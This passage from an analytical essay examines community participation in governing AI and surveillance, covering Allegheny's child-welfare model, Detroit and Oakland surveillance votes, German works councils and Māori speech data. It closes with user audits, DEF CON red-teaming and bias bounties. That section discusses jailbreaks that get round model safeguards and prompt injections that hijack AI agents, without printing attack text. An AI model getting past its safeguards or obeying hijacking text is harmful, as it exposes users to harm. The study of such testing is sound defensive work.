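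The decision to leave race out of the model comes closest to a change that the meetings might have prompted. Hornby Zeller Associates describe it straight after the discussion of disparities, but the reasons they give are an ethical analysis and the researchers' finding that including race did not make the model significantly more accurate. Administrators made the decision with ethics and legal staff. Public concern may have led someone to look into the matter, but documents like these would not necessarily show it.

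The county also answers a version of the complaint about poverty. It says that receiving public benefits does not always raise a family's score, and that for 45% of families it lowers the score compared with similar families who receive none. This counts against the simplest form of the complaint, but it does not address whether a county should judge parents partly by records that it holds mainly about people who rely on public services. Pandey and Saxena see the same shift in the county's ethical review, from a dispute about what the county should count as a sign of risk to a question about how well the data predict. The review found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument.

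The county did consult families directly for a later programme, Hello Baby, which supports families with newborns. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) lists feedback sessions with parents who had used prevention services, particularly fathers, and with staff, clinicians and judges. The county says it incorporated all the input. That can hardly be literally true unless everybody agreed, and so broad a claim makes it impossible to trace any one comment to a change. Still, the list shows that an agency can name families among the people it consulted.

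### Thirty-two speakers in Detroit

Reporters recorded what opponents of facial recognition said in public in Detroit. Police there had bought the software from DataWorks Plus in 2017 and used it with Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. WXYZ's *Detroit City Council votes to renew DPD's facial recognition contract* dates the council's approval of the original contract to July 2017, and WWJ's *Detroit council OKs contract for controversial facial recognition software* also says that the council approved the $1 million purchase. Both contradict Pandey and Saxena, who write that the city signed the 2017 contract without council approval.

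Detroit's facial recognition contract expired in July 2020. According to WXYZ, police said they needed to do more "community outreach" before asking the council to renew it. BridgeDetroit's *Detroit council approves facial recognition contract extension* reports that police kept using the software in the meantime. By then the technology had contributed to the wrongful arrests of at least two Black men, according to *Detroit facial recognition here to stay; City Council votes to extend contract* (Ikonomova, 2020).

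On 29 September 2020, Detroit City Council held a long online meeting at which 32 people spoke about the city's facial recognition contract, an overwhelming majority against it. Tawana Petty, a resident and organiser, told the council that the city was using the technology against Black residents even though it was racially biased. The council renewed the contract for two years by six votes to three. James Tate, who voted for renewal, said that many victims of crime did not feel safe and wanted the police to have every available tool, according to WDET's *Detroit City Council Approves Facial Recognition Contract Extension Despite Opposition*.

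Pandey and Saxena argue that the meaning of Petty's testimony had changed by the time of the vote. Petty had described how the city treats its Black residents. In Tate's explanation, this became one preference about safety tools, outweighed by the wishes of crime victims. Pandey and Saxena add that being ignored repeatedly is a separate harm from a bad decision, because it wears down people's ability to take part in politics. Their evidence is that Petty later described being "beyond exhausted". One organiser's remark cannot establish a general effect, although refugees in Kakuma also complained that organisations had asked for their views and then ignored them.

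The Detroit case fits the theory less well than Allegheny does. Pandey and Saxena's source for the vote is a report by WDET, a public radio station, not the council's minutes. The report quotes Petty's objection directly. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the council did not engage with it, but WDET quotes only one of the six members who voted yes. Governing's *Detroit Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition Software* mentions a lengthy discussion among council members as well as an hour of public comment. A recording might show whether any of the members answered Petty.

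It is also possible that the council understood the objection and rejected it, which elected representatives are entitled to do. The thirty-two speakers were not a representative sample of a city of about 640,000 people, and Gilman, in *Democratizing AI*, notes that people who attend public hearings tend to have more money and time than those who don't. Most Detroiters are Black, so many of the crime victims Tate had in mind presumably were too. They belonged to the affected community as much as Petty did, and a council has to weigh both groups' interests.

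The contract would have failed by five votes to four if two of the six votes in favour had gone the other way, so speakers could realistically have changed the decision. In Allegheny, administrators in the Department of Human Services appear to have made the decision themselves, which weakens the defence that voters had chosen the decision-makers.

An elected council is free to vote as it likes, but it should still explain why it found the main objection unconvincing. Tate's explanation addressed safety but not the charge of racial bias, at least in the part that WDET reported. Detroit's council later passed an ordinance on public input into surveillance, which the next section covers.

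Public pressure may also have had effects before the vote. In September 2019, after months of criticism, Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners adopted a policy that limited facial recognition to investigations of violent crimes and home invasions and banned its use on live video. Pandey and Saxena list a July 2019 draft of the policy and the 2019 policy itself among their documents, but do not report what changed between the two. Comparing them would have been a good test of whether opponents won any limits on the technology, though they failed to stop it.

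### Recording a refusal

Pandey and Saxena chose their three cases because each shows the trap in a different form. This is a reasonable way to develop an idea, but it cannot show how common the trap is. All three cases are American and involve well-organised opponents. Pandey and Saxena say they would be refuted by a single case in which a well-designed participatory process made a public agency accountable for an AI system in use, without any outside legal authority. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed. But because this test covers only systems in use, it leaves out cases where an agency listened to objections and dropped its plans, which is the outcome many objectors want.

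American environmental law offers a partial test because it has required agencies to consult the public about major projects for decades. A 1969 law requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before approving any project that might significantly affect the environment. Gilman cites research which found that public participation leads to better decisions on average, and that the process sometimes pushes agencies to abandon projects the public would probably oppose. Few procedures generate more paperwork, so documentation alone cannot explain why refusals are filtered out.

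An environmental impact statement has to consider the option of taking no action, so "do not build this" is in the record before anyone speaks. An agency consulting people about an AI system could do the same, and report how many participants opposed having the system at all, what reasons they gave, and how the decision-maker answered them.

Pandey and Saxena similarly recommend requiring agencies to publish demands not to deploy a system. This is in some tension with their view that better records leave the trap in place. They would presumably reply that a record of dissent only helps if somebody outside the agency can act on it, and they also call for independent oversight bodies with powers set by law.

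Gilman also describes tenants who successfully refused an AI system without any consultation. In 2019, the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilised building in Brooklyn, told tenants that facial recognition would replace their keys. The tenants worried that it would be less accurate for women and people of colour, and that the landlord might use the data to evict them. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan.

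## Community bodies with legal powers over AI systems

The tenants in Brooklyn had no vote on facial recognition, so they depended on protest, lawyers and a landlord who eventually gave way. Oakland, California, must by law review surveillance technology before using it. The Privacy Advisory Commission, a panel of volunteers, examines each proposal, and the police may not go ahead until the elected city council has considered the commission's recommendation and voted. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed similar laws, according to a count that Pandey and Saxena cite.

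The commission grew out of a 2013 dispute over the Domain Awareness Center, a planned hub for more than 700 cameras, licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors and facial recognition software. The Oaklandside (2021) reports that the council limited the centre to the port and airport after residents and civil liberties groups objected. A temporary citizens' committee wrote the centre's privacy policy, and in January 2016 the council set up a permanent commission.

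### How Oakland approves a technology

Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the procedure for a new technology:

1. Before city staff seek money or invite proposals, they notify the commission's chair, who puts the matter on the next agenda.
2. Staff submit an impact report and a use policy. The report covers costs, possible bias, alternatives and other cities' experience. The policy, which is legally enforceable, covers matters such as who may see the data and how long the city keeps it.
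3. The commission recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff can go to the council without one.
4. The council considers the recommendation at a public meeting. It may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would be as effective.
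5. Every year, staff report on how they used the technology, who received the data, what people complained about and whether it worked. The commission reviews the report, and the council then looks again at its finding on costs and benefits. If the council reverses that finding, the city must stop using the technology.

The council is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the police cannot lawfully start without its vote. The commission is not a gate. It can delay a system but not block one, because its "reject" is only advice and a proposal proceeds after 90 days if the commission has not responded.

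An advisory board like this would normally count as tokenism on Arnstein's ladder. Oakland's has more force because the council must make specific findings after hearing from it, and because anyone can sue if the city breaks the ordinance or a use policy. People whose data the city has unlawfully collected or shared can claim at least $1,000 or $100 per day of the violation, whichever is greater, and the city pays winners' legal fees. However, the ordinance does not require the council to answer the commission's reasons. A council that believes cameras reduce crime can find that the benefits outweigh the costs without addressing the commission's main objection.

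Some technologies never reach the commission because the city is not allowed to use them. In 2019 Oakland became the third American city to ban facial recognition. The 2021 amendments, which the commission helped refine, extended the ban to other ways of identifying people at a distance, such as by their gait, and to software that predicts where crime will happen or who will commit it.

### Nine volunteers

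The mayor appoints the commission's nine members, with five council votes needed to confirm. Under the Oakland City Council's founding ordinance, each council member can recommend one person, and at least six commissioners must live in Oakland. Commissioners are unpaid and cannot be elected officials, according to Government Technology.

Most of the commission's members in 2021 worked in privacy or technology. One managed "responsible innovation" at Facebook, and another had been San Francisco's chief technology officer. *Petition for Writ* (2021), from a lawsuit Brian Hofer brought while he chaired the commission, describes it as a body of "subject-matter experts". The members' claim to a say therefore rests mainly on expertise. They are also affected, because cameras scan their cars like everyone else's, but the rules reserve no seat for people whom the police have wrongly stopped, or for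 immigrants who fear that federal agents will get the data.

Hofer happened to have such experience. In 2019, after a plate reader wrongly identified his rental car as stolen, two deputies from a neighbouring county's sheriff's office pulled him and his brother over and drew their guns. But Hofer was on the commission as a privacy advocate, and the appointment rules did not ensure that his successor would have had a similar experience.

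Representation by district is also patchy. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) for September shows two of the nine seats vacant, including the one for District 5, which contains Fruitvale, a centre of the city's Latino community. When the mayor later nominated two new members, a resident complained in a comment on the City of Oakland's *Appointments To Privacy Advisory Commission* that both worked for the same company, where one was senior to the other. The resident wanted the city to recruit more widely instead of choosing from people who had already applied.

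### The missing audits

The commission can only judge what the police show it. In 2019, Hofer began asking for records of how the police used plate readers, which were then mounted on 35 patrol vehicles. Although he chaired an official city commission, the department told him to file a public records request and never handed over everything he asked for.

In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years because the police had not produced the annual audits. A council committee instead ordered the police to supply the documents. At a meeting in August, the police admitted that nobody had done the audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. They had also been keeping scans for two years, although their own policy allowed only six months. The records they did supply showed that the FBI had unrestricted access to the data.

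Hofer sued the city in September 2021 under the ordinance, which lets anyone sue. He acted as an individual and as head of the advocacy group Secure Justice, not on the commission's behalf. The city's chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, attributed the problems to "missteps and misunderstandings" and did not think any department was deliberately obstructing the commission. Whatever the cause, the commission had to assess a system without knowing who had used the data.

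The commission had no lawyer or investigator, and its only assigned employee, DeVries, also had other duties. Seattle's privacy programme, by comparison, had 18 staff, three of whom worked full-time on that city's surveillance law. Two Oakland commissioners privately asked Hofer whether they should resign in protest. Hofer concluded that the model could not work without an inspector general, a full-time official with access to the data. Pandey and Saxena similarly argue that the problem in Oakland had shifted from whether officials would acknowledge objections to whether they would obey the law.

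The police and the commission eventually agreed on an amended policy for plate readers. In a City of Oakland statement, the police chief called the compromise "essential" and said it would protect privacy while letting officers do their job.

### Licence-plate cameras in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Oakland had about 290 fixed cameras from the company Flock Safety. Their software reads number plates, alerts police to stolen or wanted vehicles and lets investigators trace where a vehicle has been. The police wanted to add 40 cameras that can turn and zoom, and to connect privately owned security cameras to the same system.

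In October 2025 Oakland's privacy commission voted 4–2 to advise the council not to adopt the use policy that the police needed before they could connect private cameras, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*. Opponents feared that federal agencies would use the data to find immigrants, or people who had come to California for reproductive or gender-affirming care.

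Piedmont Exedra reports that the council's public safety committee split 2–2 on the proposal in November. People following it expected an amended version to return to that committee, but another committee sent the proposal straight to the full council. In December the council heard 145 speakers for and against and approved the two-year, $2.25 million contract by seven votes to one.

The council therefore rejected the commission's advice, although it added some protections. Two council members, one of whom had voted against the plan in committee, proposed further safeguards against sharing data with agencies outside California and a framework for five independent audits during the contract. These changes address some of the commission's concerns. The public campaign made the same complaints, so it is impossible to tell how much the commission's vote contributed to the changes.

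The police credited the cameras with 98 arrests and the recovery of 32 vehicles and 29 guns since July 2024, and also cited a fall in homicides and carjackings. Some of those arrests might have happened without the cameras, and crime can fall for many reasons. The ordinance requires the council to weigh benefits against costs but sets no standard for the evidence.

Eight months later, the city had still not signed the contract. In Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), the local reporter behind the Oakland Observer says the police confirmed this, and that the extra cameras had therefore not arrived. The reporter did not know why the city had not signed, but one theory was that it was waiting to see how a pending lawsuit turned out. The existing cameras kept running, possibly under an agreement with the state highway patrol. The expansion that the commission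 opposed had not happened by August 2026, but there is no evidence that the commission stopped it.

In June 2026 the commission took a much more favourable view of the cameras already in place. Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) includes draft minutes recording a 5–0 vote that the benefits of plate readers outweighed the costs and that civil liberties "are safeguarded". The commission also backed a policy change that would let the police share plate data with two other city departments in illegal dumping cases, and asked them to report a year later on whether this had worked. The commission's July agenda included a report on allegations that two intelligence-sharing networks had accessed Oakland's Flock data in breach of state law.

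The October vote was on an expansion and the June vote was on a review of existing use, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. The commission's membership had also changed. Only three of the seven members listed in September 2025 were still listed in July 2026, and Hofer was not one of them. At the June meeting, the five members present unanimously approved all seven reports on surveillance technology or data systems. Five of the reports passed without any recorded discussion, though the minutes may be incomplete and some of the reports may have been uncontroversial. Still, volunteers reviewing seven reports in an evening could easily slip into the habitual approval seen among users of AI agents.

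### Detroit's exception for emergencies

Detroit passed its own ordinance in 2021, a year after the campaign against facial recognition failed to stop the contract renewal. Pandey and Saxena report that it requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. An exception for emergencies, or "exigent circumstances", lets the police continue or expand surveillance without the council's approval. According to Pandey and Saxena, the police decide what counts as an emergency, and the approval process is held in closed session. The organiser Tawana Petty warned that repeated extensions could cancel out the policy, and called this "a predictable slippery slope".

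Oakland also leaves the initial decision to the police. Its exception applies when they believe in good faith that there is a danger of death or serious injury, or that someone is about to destroy evidence of such a danger. It also covers events of 10,000 or more people that might draw national media attention and are likely to involve emergencies, which could include a large protest.

Oakland is stricter about what happens afterwards. The police must stop using the technology when the emergency or event ends and report what they did at the commission's next meeting. They must also return any equipment they acquired within seven days, unless the council approves the equipment or grants an extension. Some exception is reasonable, because police responding to a kidnapping cannot wait for a monthly meeting. A public report after each use would let residents see whether the police were declaring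 emergencies too often, which is harder to detect when the discussion is private.

### German works councils

A works council in Germany has a stronger legal position than Oakland's commission. Employees elect the council, and its right of co-determination means the employer cannot introduce a monitoring device without its agreement. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints half of the committee's members, and a neutral person chairs it. An employer that goes ahead without agreement risks a court order to stop.

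The courts apply this rule to any device capable of monitoring staff, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. In December 2016 the Federal Labour Court applied it to the Facebook page of a blood donation service, where visitors had posted complaints about employees. The employer could keep the page, but needed the works council's agreement to let visitors post publicly on it. The case didn't involve advanced AI, but the same rule covers software that scores employees' phone calls or ranks them by output.

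The right depends on monitoring, so it does not cover every use of AI at work. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to order a company to block ChatGPT. Employees were using it in a web browser through private accounts, so the employer could not see what they did with it. A works council that objected to ChatGPT because it might replace jobs would have to rely on weaker rights to information and consultation.

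Works councils also have resources that Oakland's volunteers lack. The employer pays a works council's costs, and since 2021 the law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. In UTOPIA, a Scandinavian project of the 1980s, workers helped design their own technology. Pandey and Saxena attribute the workers' influence to the trade union behind the agreement, because the union was independent of the employer.

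### Māori speech recordings

A community can also get a veto by holding something that developers need. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wanted software to transcribe its archive of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2018 it asked people to read sentences aloud, and in about ten days some 2,500 volunteers recorded around 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used these recordings to train its own speech recognition system.

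Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and its licence allows only uses that benefit Māori. Unlike many language projects, it did not release the data openly. It turned down an approach from Lionbridge, an American company that supplied language data to technology firms. Lionbridge could not get the recordings elsewhere because nobody else had them.

Te Hiku had no such control over Māori speech elsewhere. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recognition model, on audio from the web, which by Te Hiku's account included more than 1,300 hours of te reo Māori. A community that holds a dataset can refuse to help build a system, but a developer with another source of data can build it anyway.

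Newer projects aim to keep communities in charge after a system starts running. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* describes a voice-based crisis reporting system in Malawi, where community councils are meant to oversee data practices, model updates and deployment. In the Philippines, a similar project would let Indigenous communities control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge. Both projects are at an early stage, and neither has yet reported a decision that a community changed.

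### Delay, activists and vetoes

Review by a community body takes time and money. In Malawi, the cost of travel, translation and payments to participants exceeds a typical AI development budget, and community meetings may be too slow for an emergency. Oakland limits the delay from its commission's review to 90 days. Under the city's 2021 amendments, departments also no longer had to return repeatedly for technology that already had an approved policy, which suggests that the original process was cumbersome. DeVries saw some benefit in the paperwork, because writing an impact report made staff think about privacy, often for the first time. The longest delay to the Flock expansion came after the council had approved it.

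A second worry is that organised activists will take over such a body. People who do years of unpaid privacy work probably care more about privacy than most residents do. CityLab (2019) described Oakland's commission as possibly the most aggressive of its kind, and City of Oakland (2017) records that the commission drafted the surveillance ordinance with city staff. Other residents want more cameras. Tuan Ngo, a Vietnamese immigrant, told the December meeting that cameras were needed to protect immigrant businesses from crime.

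The record since then does not look much like capture. The mayor and council choose the commission's members, the council rejected the commission's advice on plate readers in 2021 and 2025, and the commission sided with the police in 2026. The complaint about unelected people vetoing public policy does not apply to Oakland, because elected politicians make the final decision. The complaint is stronger against Te Hiku, which answers to no electorate, although refusing to hand over its own recordings is hardly a veto over public policy. Works councils can delay an employer's plans, but employees elect them and a conciliation committee can overrule them.

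The commission has had its clearest successes in setting conditions. At its second meeting, in 2016, a police official publicly explained for the first time how the department used cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone mast to locate people's phones. Police had used the simulators since 2006. The commission wrote a policy requiring warrants and annual reports, and the council adopted it. The commission also investigated police assistance with an immigration raid in 2017 and uncovered a little-known agreement with the federal immigration agency, which the council later ended.

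Showing that these laws get systems switched off is harder. San Diego has a similar review process, in which departments must take an impact report and use policy to a privacy board before seeking the council's approval, according to the City of San Diego. In October 2026, a council committee voted unanimously to advance a proposal to cancel the city's Flock contract (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*). The full council then voted unanimously to shut off the cameras, according to the campaign site DeFlock The USA (2026, *San Diego Ends Flock Contract*). But the vote is weak evidence that San Diego's board caused the shutdown, because concern about Flock had spread well beyond cities with strong review boards.

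Councils can also reject cameras by refusing to pay for them. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the council of Albany, a small city near Oakland, let its Flock contract end and turned down a Motorola replacement with fewer cameras. Concerns about immigration enforcement came up in that debate too.

An ordinance like Oakland's has more effect on what a council and its residents know when they decide. The Oakland police must publish an annual report. The report for 2025 showed that the cameras had captured number plates about 638 million times and that dozens of other agencies could search the results. Residents who want the council to withdraw its permission for the unsigned contract can cite those figures.

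## How user audits and public red-teaming select findings

Oakland's commissioners depended on the police for records, but people who use a chatbot or an image generator can see some of its faults for themselves. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a student from Pakistan who asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of "Pakistani people" and at first saw nothing wrong. But the pictures were of much worse quality than those it made of "Indian people", and the student reported this as unfair.

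In a user audit, people who use a system try many inputs to look for harmful behaviour. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail so that its developer can find and fix the faults. In a bias bounty, a company offers prizes for evidence that its system is biased. For a finding to change the system, someone has to invite the test, or at least allow it. Whoever found the fault then has to describe it, and the developer has to accept the report, rank it against others and act on it.

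### Lippmann, Dewey and the hackers

In May 2023 the White House announced that leading AI developers would let the public test their models at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. They made 2,702 submissions, according to ITPro Today, or about one for every 61 messages. The organisers judged 76% of attempts to produce faulty maths successful, compared with 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information. Someone can look up the right answer in all three categories, which is less true of complaints about stereotypes.

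People have long disagreed about whether the public can judge technical matters. The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925) that nobody has time to form an informed opinion on every question a modern government faces. He wanted experts to govern, and thought the public could do little more than support or oppose them, for example through votes, strikes and boycotts. The philosopher John Dewey answered in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that experts who never hear what people need end up serving the few. He accepted that most people cannot carry out technical investigations, but thought they could judge what the results meant for their common concerns.

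Both men left the investigating to experts, but they disagreed about who should decide what to investigate and what to do about the results. The Pakistani student's report supports Dewey, because noticing the difference took personal interest and no technical skill. Showing that the difference was not a fluke would take many more pictures and some statistics, and an expert would do that better.

In most public exercises, people look for faults and leave the rest to the developer. A few exercises have been closer to Dewey's idea. In February 2024, organisers in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined red-teaming with discussion of how AI might affect Black life. One participant thought the event was too demanding for beginners.

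### Who tests, and what they may test

Testers tend to find the faults they came to look for. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a second DEF CON exercise, in August 2024, where most reports were about getting round a model's safeguards, as one would expect from hackers. The students in Deng and colleagues' study mostly looked for social bias. Of the 205 labels they used for affected groups, 37% were for race and 32% for gender, and no report combined disability with education.

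Organisers also influence testers through the examples they provide. Students who looked at more of Deng and colleagues' sample audits filed more reports for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77), but some of those reports closely copied the examples. After seeing an example about "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles, one student reported on "professional" and "unprofessional" headshots. The website also pointed out neglected topics, which led one student to look into disability, but race and gender still dominated.

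People who test a commercial model without an invitation may break its terms of service and risk losing their account or facing a lawsuit. McGregor and colleagues want legal protection for independent testers, even if the developer has no reporting programme.

Companies that invite reports limit what they will pay for. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty that mainly covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of the company's own information, and ways of evading account restrictions. Attacks that use text to hijack someone's agent must work at least half the time to qualify. The programme excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), although OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular dangers such as biological risks. OpenAI may also reward other faults that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. SecurityWeek reports that Google's AI bounty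 of October 2025 also excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. Google still encourages researchers to report these problems, but does not think a reward programme is the right way to deal with them.

The Pakistani student would probably earn nothing from either company for a similar report. The fault involves no attacker or leak, and no single picture is wrong. It appears only when someone compares two sets of pictures, so a rule about how often one bad output recurs doesn't fit it.

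### Putting a harm into words

People who sense that something is wrong often struggle to explain it. Deng and colleagues first watched 11 members of the public test Stable Diffusion, and all of them had this difficulty. One compared images for "Rich People" and "Poor People" and noticed that the poor people all dressed in the same style, but could not say why that was a problem.

Deng and colleagues also interviewed seven industry practitioners who worked on generative AI and wanted to know what users had seen, why they thought it was harmful, and to whom. The researchers built a website, WeAudit, with a form that has separate questions about each of these and about how the pictures would look if the problem were fixed. Users can also tick a box to say that a report concerns their own identity or people they know. The site shows the results of two prompts side by side.

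In the main study, 45 students at an American university used the site for 40 minutes. They submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. They tried about five sets of prompts for every report, so a company that paid only for reports would leave much of the work unpaid.

Ten industry practitioners then reviewed the results, and all of them found that the reports helped them understand the harms users saw. Several singled out the answers about why something was harmful and to whom. But dozens of reports were hard to interpret, and some practitioners wanted users to rate the severity of each harm. Deng and colleagues call the findings actionable, but the practitioners only imagined acting on them. The tests took place outside their own work, and the study did not follow any report through to a repair.

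The researchers also paid 84 people on Prolific to check the reports. They asked the checkers whether they could understand why the reporter found the output harmful, which is easier than agreeing that it was. On average, 80% said they could. When many could not, the report was usually written unclearly. But in a few cases every member of the research team understood the harm while most of the checkers did not, so a developer that kept only the reports most checkers understood would have discarded these. Deng and colleagues suspect that the students who wrote them belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the checkers. They did not test this, but 55 of the 84 checkers identified as white, and men outnumbered women by about two to one.

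### Reports drafted by AI

An AI system could help people who find the form difficult. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) asked 71 students, most of whom had no red-teaming experience, to find faults in a chatbot that recommends products. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with AI tools that suggested tests, identified possible failures and drafted the report.

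On average, 14.2% of a student's tests succeeded with the tools, compared with 4.0% without them. Students also tried a wider range of strategies with the tools, although as a group they had already covered every strategy without AI. Of the 71 students, 35 found no faults either way. Students decided whether their own tests had succeeded, so the increase may partly reflect an AI tool's feedback that something had gone wrong.

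Students submitted the AI system's draft unchanged in 150 of the 160 reports written with the tool available. One student said of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The typical report grew from 16 words to 52, but the extra words mostly came from the AI system, so a developer could not assume that they described what the student had noticed.

Park and colleagues also report that students chose the same category of failure as the AI tool in 264 of the 275 cases it flagged. This is weaker evidence of deference than it seems, because students counted only 51 of all their AI-assisted tests as successes. In at least 213 of the matching cases, therefore, they did not think their test had worked.

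### Two hundred reports at DEF CON

The 2023 exercise collected individual bad answers from many models. The 2024 exercise focused on the process of reporting flaws in one model, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University. That model was OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, with a safety filter called WildGuard. McGregor and colleagues, several of whom worked on OLMo's safety programme, report that 495 participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

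To win money, participants had to show that the system did not match its model card, a document describing its intended uses and test results. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether each reported flaw was significant, supported by the evidence, and inconsistent with the card. The Allen Institute had developed the model, so it was helping to judge complaints about its own work. Volunteers argued on the participants' behalf in discussions with the panel.

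The panel began with quick checks and spent more time only on reports that passed them. It returned most reports at the first check because the flaw seemed insignificant. The most common problem was that the participant had shown only one example of a known type of failure. A language model's answers vary, so a single bad answer might be a rare accident.

During the first day, the panel introduced $50 prizes for interesting single examples and kept $500 prizes for systematic failures. By the end of the day it had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, because participants could produce them in bulk. The panel's early rejections had frustrated one security engineer, and this change did so again. After several conversations with the panel, the engineer demonstrated systematic failures and eventually earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer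 would have given up without the early $50 prizes. They also think the event would have failed without people on hand to help. Someone filling in a web form at home would not have that help.

Another participant, with a background in policy research, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false. In response, the panel added a statement to the model card that OLMo was not for legal advice. This might deter a careful user, but it did not stop the model from giving the advice. The organisers also discovered that they had set up WildGuard more permissively than they expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer. McGregor and colleagues say that the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard will benefit from the reports.

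Judging a system against its own documentation gives everyone a clear standard, but it lets a developer define away a flaw by promising less. If a model card made no claim about how well an image generator depicts different nationalities, the Pakistani student's report would not count as describing a flaw.

### From a user audit to a bias bounty

Users can also audit a system without an invitation. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the software that cropped photos for previews seemed to favour white faces. They tested it by posting long images with a white person at one end and a Black person at the other and checking which face appeared in the preview. Twitter then ran its own tests and found a modest bias towards white people and towards women. In May 2021 it announced that it had stopped cropping most photos automatically and had concluded that people should decide how to crop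 them. The users had no report form or vote, but their complaints were public, easy to repeat and embarrassing to the company.

That summer Twitter held a bias bounty on the same cropping software. It awarded points using its own scale of harms, and some members of Queer in AI, a group of LGBTQ+ researchers, were disappointed that the scale missed harms common among queer people. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop they organised at a 2022 conference on fairness in computing, where nine teams of about three to five people discussed how bounties should work.

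The organisers had expected suggestions for a better scoring scale, but participants raised broader objections. Some teams doubted that companies' standards reflected the views of marginalised people. Others feared that a company would rank harms by how many users they affected, which puts small groups at a disadvantage. Suppose a company multiplies severity by the number of people affected. A fault that reveals the sexuality of 100 people, with a severity of 9, would score 900. A minor annoyance that affects 10,000 people, with a severity of 1, would score 10,000.

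One participant rejected a single severity scale because child protection workers may see removing a child as good while the family sees it as a serious harm. Teams also worried that taking part could expose people, since reporting a harm to queer people might reveal the reporter's identity.

One team wrote that "we don't want random tech companies to have ownership of this" and suggested that companies supply tools while trusted local organisations look after the data. Another team imagined a coalition of researchers and affected communities in which the communities could veto an AI system entirely. A third team argued that the right response to a report is sometimes to stop using the system, as Twitter largely did.

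Dennler and colleagues' workshop does not establish their conclusion that bounties cannot be effective unless communities own them. Only two of the nine teams discussed ownership and incentives, and all the participants were comfortable with technology and attending an academic conference. One team asked whether community-owned bounties would reproduce the same power structures. The workshop gives better support to the narrower criticism that a company can exclude harms it has not thought of when it writes the scoring scale.

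OpenAI and Google have since launched bounty programs in which the company decides what is in scope, how to score reports and how much to pay. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI pays up to $7,500, at its discretion, for reports that identify a serious, consistently reproducible fault and recommend a fix. This puts people who can describe a harm but not how to fix it at a disadvantage.

Community-led audits, by contrast, start with the people a system harms. In the method set out in Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits*, these people first choose the system to study, such as one that scores loan applications. Auditors then interview them, study the technology and the law, and find out who is responsible. Community members help collect evidence, for instance by donating records of their dealings with the system or taking part in experiments. They can use the results in campaigns, proposals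 to regulators or lawsuits. This lets a community study a system whose owner would never hold a bounty. But the owner does not have to cooperate or reply, so the community may need publicity or a court to get a response.

### What the case for triage justifies

Developers cannot investigate every report they receive. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small scientific peer review, and their panel had 200 reports to judge at a two-day event. Some participants made claims that did not match their own data. An open bounty would attract more reports, from people with more varied knowledge. Paying for every jailbreak would reward people for sending near-copies.

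These are good reasons to filter reports, but they do not justify every filter.

| Difficulty | Reasonable filter | Filter that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Many people report the same fault | Merge the reports and pay once | Losing the number of people who reported it |
| The fault appears only sometimes | Ask for complete logs and repeated tests | Using one threshold for every kind of harm |
| There are too few reviewers | Make quick checks first | Ignoring people with no record of successful reports |
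| Reviewers do not understand the harm | Ask someone who knows the affected group | Rejecting the report by majority vote |

Under an earlier version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, the company paid nothing for problems it already knew about. That is a fair way to award prizes, but a developer still needs to know whether one person or 500 people have encountered a fault.

OpenAI's 50% threshold spares its staff from chasing attacks they cannot reproduce. However, an attack that works one time in ten could still hijack about 100 agents if someone sent it to 1,000. Luck also affects who passes. If an attack works 60% of the time, it has about a one in six chance of working fewer than five times in ten tries. A developer could accept a lower rate for more serious harms and run further tests itself.

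McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system that considers people's past success when filtering their submissions, like the one used by Bugcrowd, the bounty platform that handled the DEF CON reports. This would save time, but it would favour professional bug hunters over someone who reports a single fault because it affected them personally. Reviewers could reserve some places in the queue for newcomers.

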